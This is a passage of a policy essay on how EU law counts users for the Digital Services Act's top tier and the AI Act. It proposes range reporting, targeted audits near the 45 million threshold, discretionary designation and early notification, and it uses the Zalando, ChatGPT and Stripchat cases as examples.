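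One remedy is to require a range instead of a single figure. Zalando could have reported between 30 million and 83 million users and explained the difference. Because the threshold lies inside that range, the regulator would know to look more closely. It could safely ignore a service with a range of 2 million to 6 million. Gasiola and colleagues similarly recommend estimating probability under several interpretations.

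The law would still have to specify which end of the range determines the tier. It could use the upper end unless the provider can justify a lower figure, which would follow the logic of the Zalando ruling and reward providers for keeping good records. But this would be harsh on developers of downloadable models, who can't see who uses their models. A regulator could instead ask the companies that host those models for usage figures.

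Outside auditors can check the logs and definitions behind a count, but regulators can't afford to examine every service closely. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the cost of the DSA tasks that the fees cover at €42.56 million in 2025. The top tier had 24 services by the end of that year, so these tasks, which include more than counting users, cost an average of almost €1.8 million per service. It would be cheaper to audit only the counts near the 45 million threshold, such as those between 30 million and 60 million. That would require exact figures from services that now report only "below 45 million".

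If regulators could designate services below the threshold, companies would have much less to gain by stopping at 44.9 million users. The Commission has a similar power over general-purpose models under the AI Act, but not over platforms under the DSA. Under the DSA, it can correct a platform's user count, but it cannot put a service with 40 million real users in the top tier. But such a power would give small companies less certainty than a fixed threshold does, so a regulator that has it should have to publish its criteria and reasons.

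Regulators also need to keep up with growth in user numbers. About ten months passed between OpenAI's first figure above the threshold and ChatGPT's designation, and the extra duties do not apply until the end of December 2026. ChatGPT search had earlier grown 3.7-fold from one reporting period to the next. At that rate, a service with 13 million users would pass the 45 million threshold by its next report. A law could require providers to notify the regulator as soon as they expect to cross the threshold, as the AI Act does for training computation.

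The DSA makes it harder for services to leave the top tier. The Commission ends a designation only after a service has stayed below 45 million users for a full year, so a company can't escape its duties through a brief drop in users. The adult site Stripchat lost its designation in May 2025, and its extra duties ended four months later. But the Commission continued an investigation it had already opened into the site, and issued preliminary findings in March 2026.
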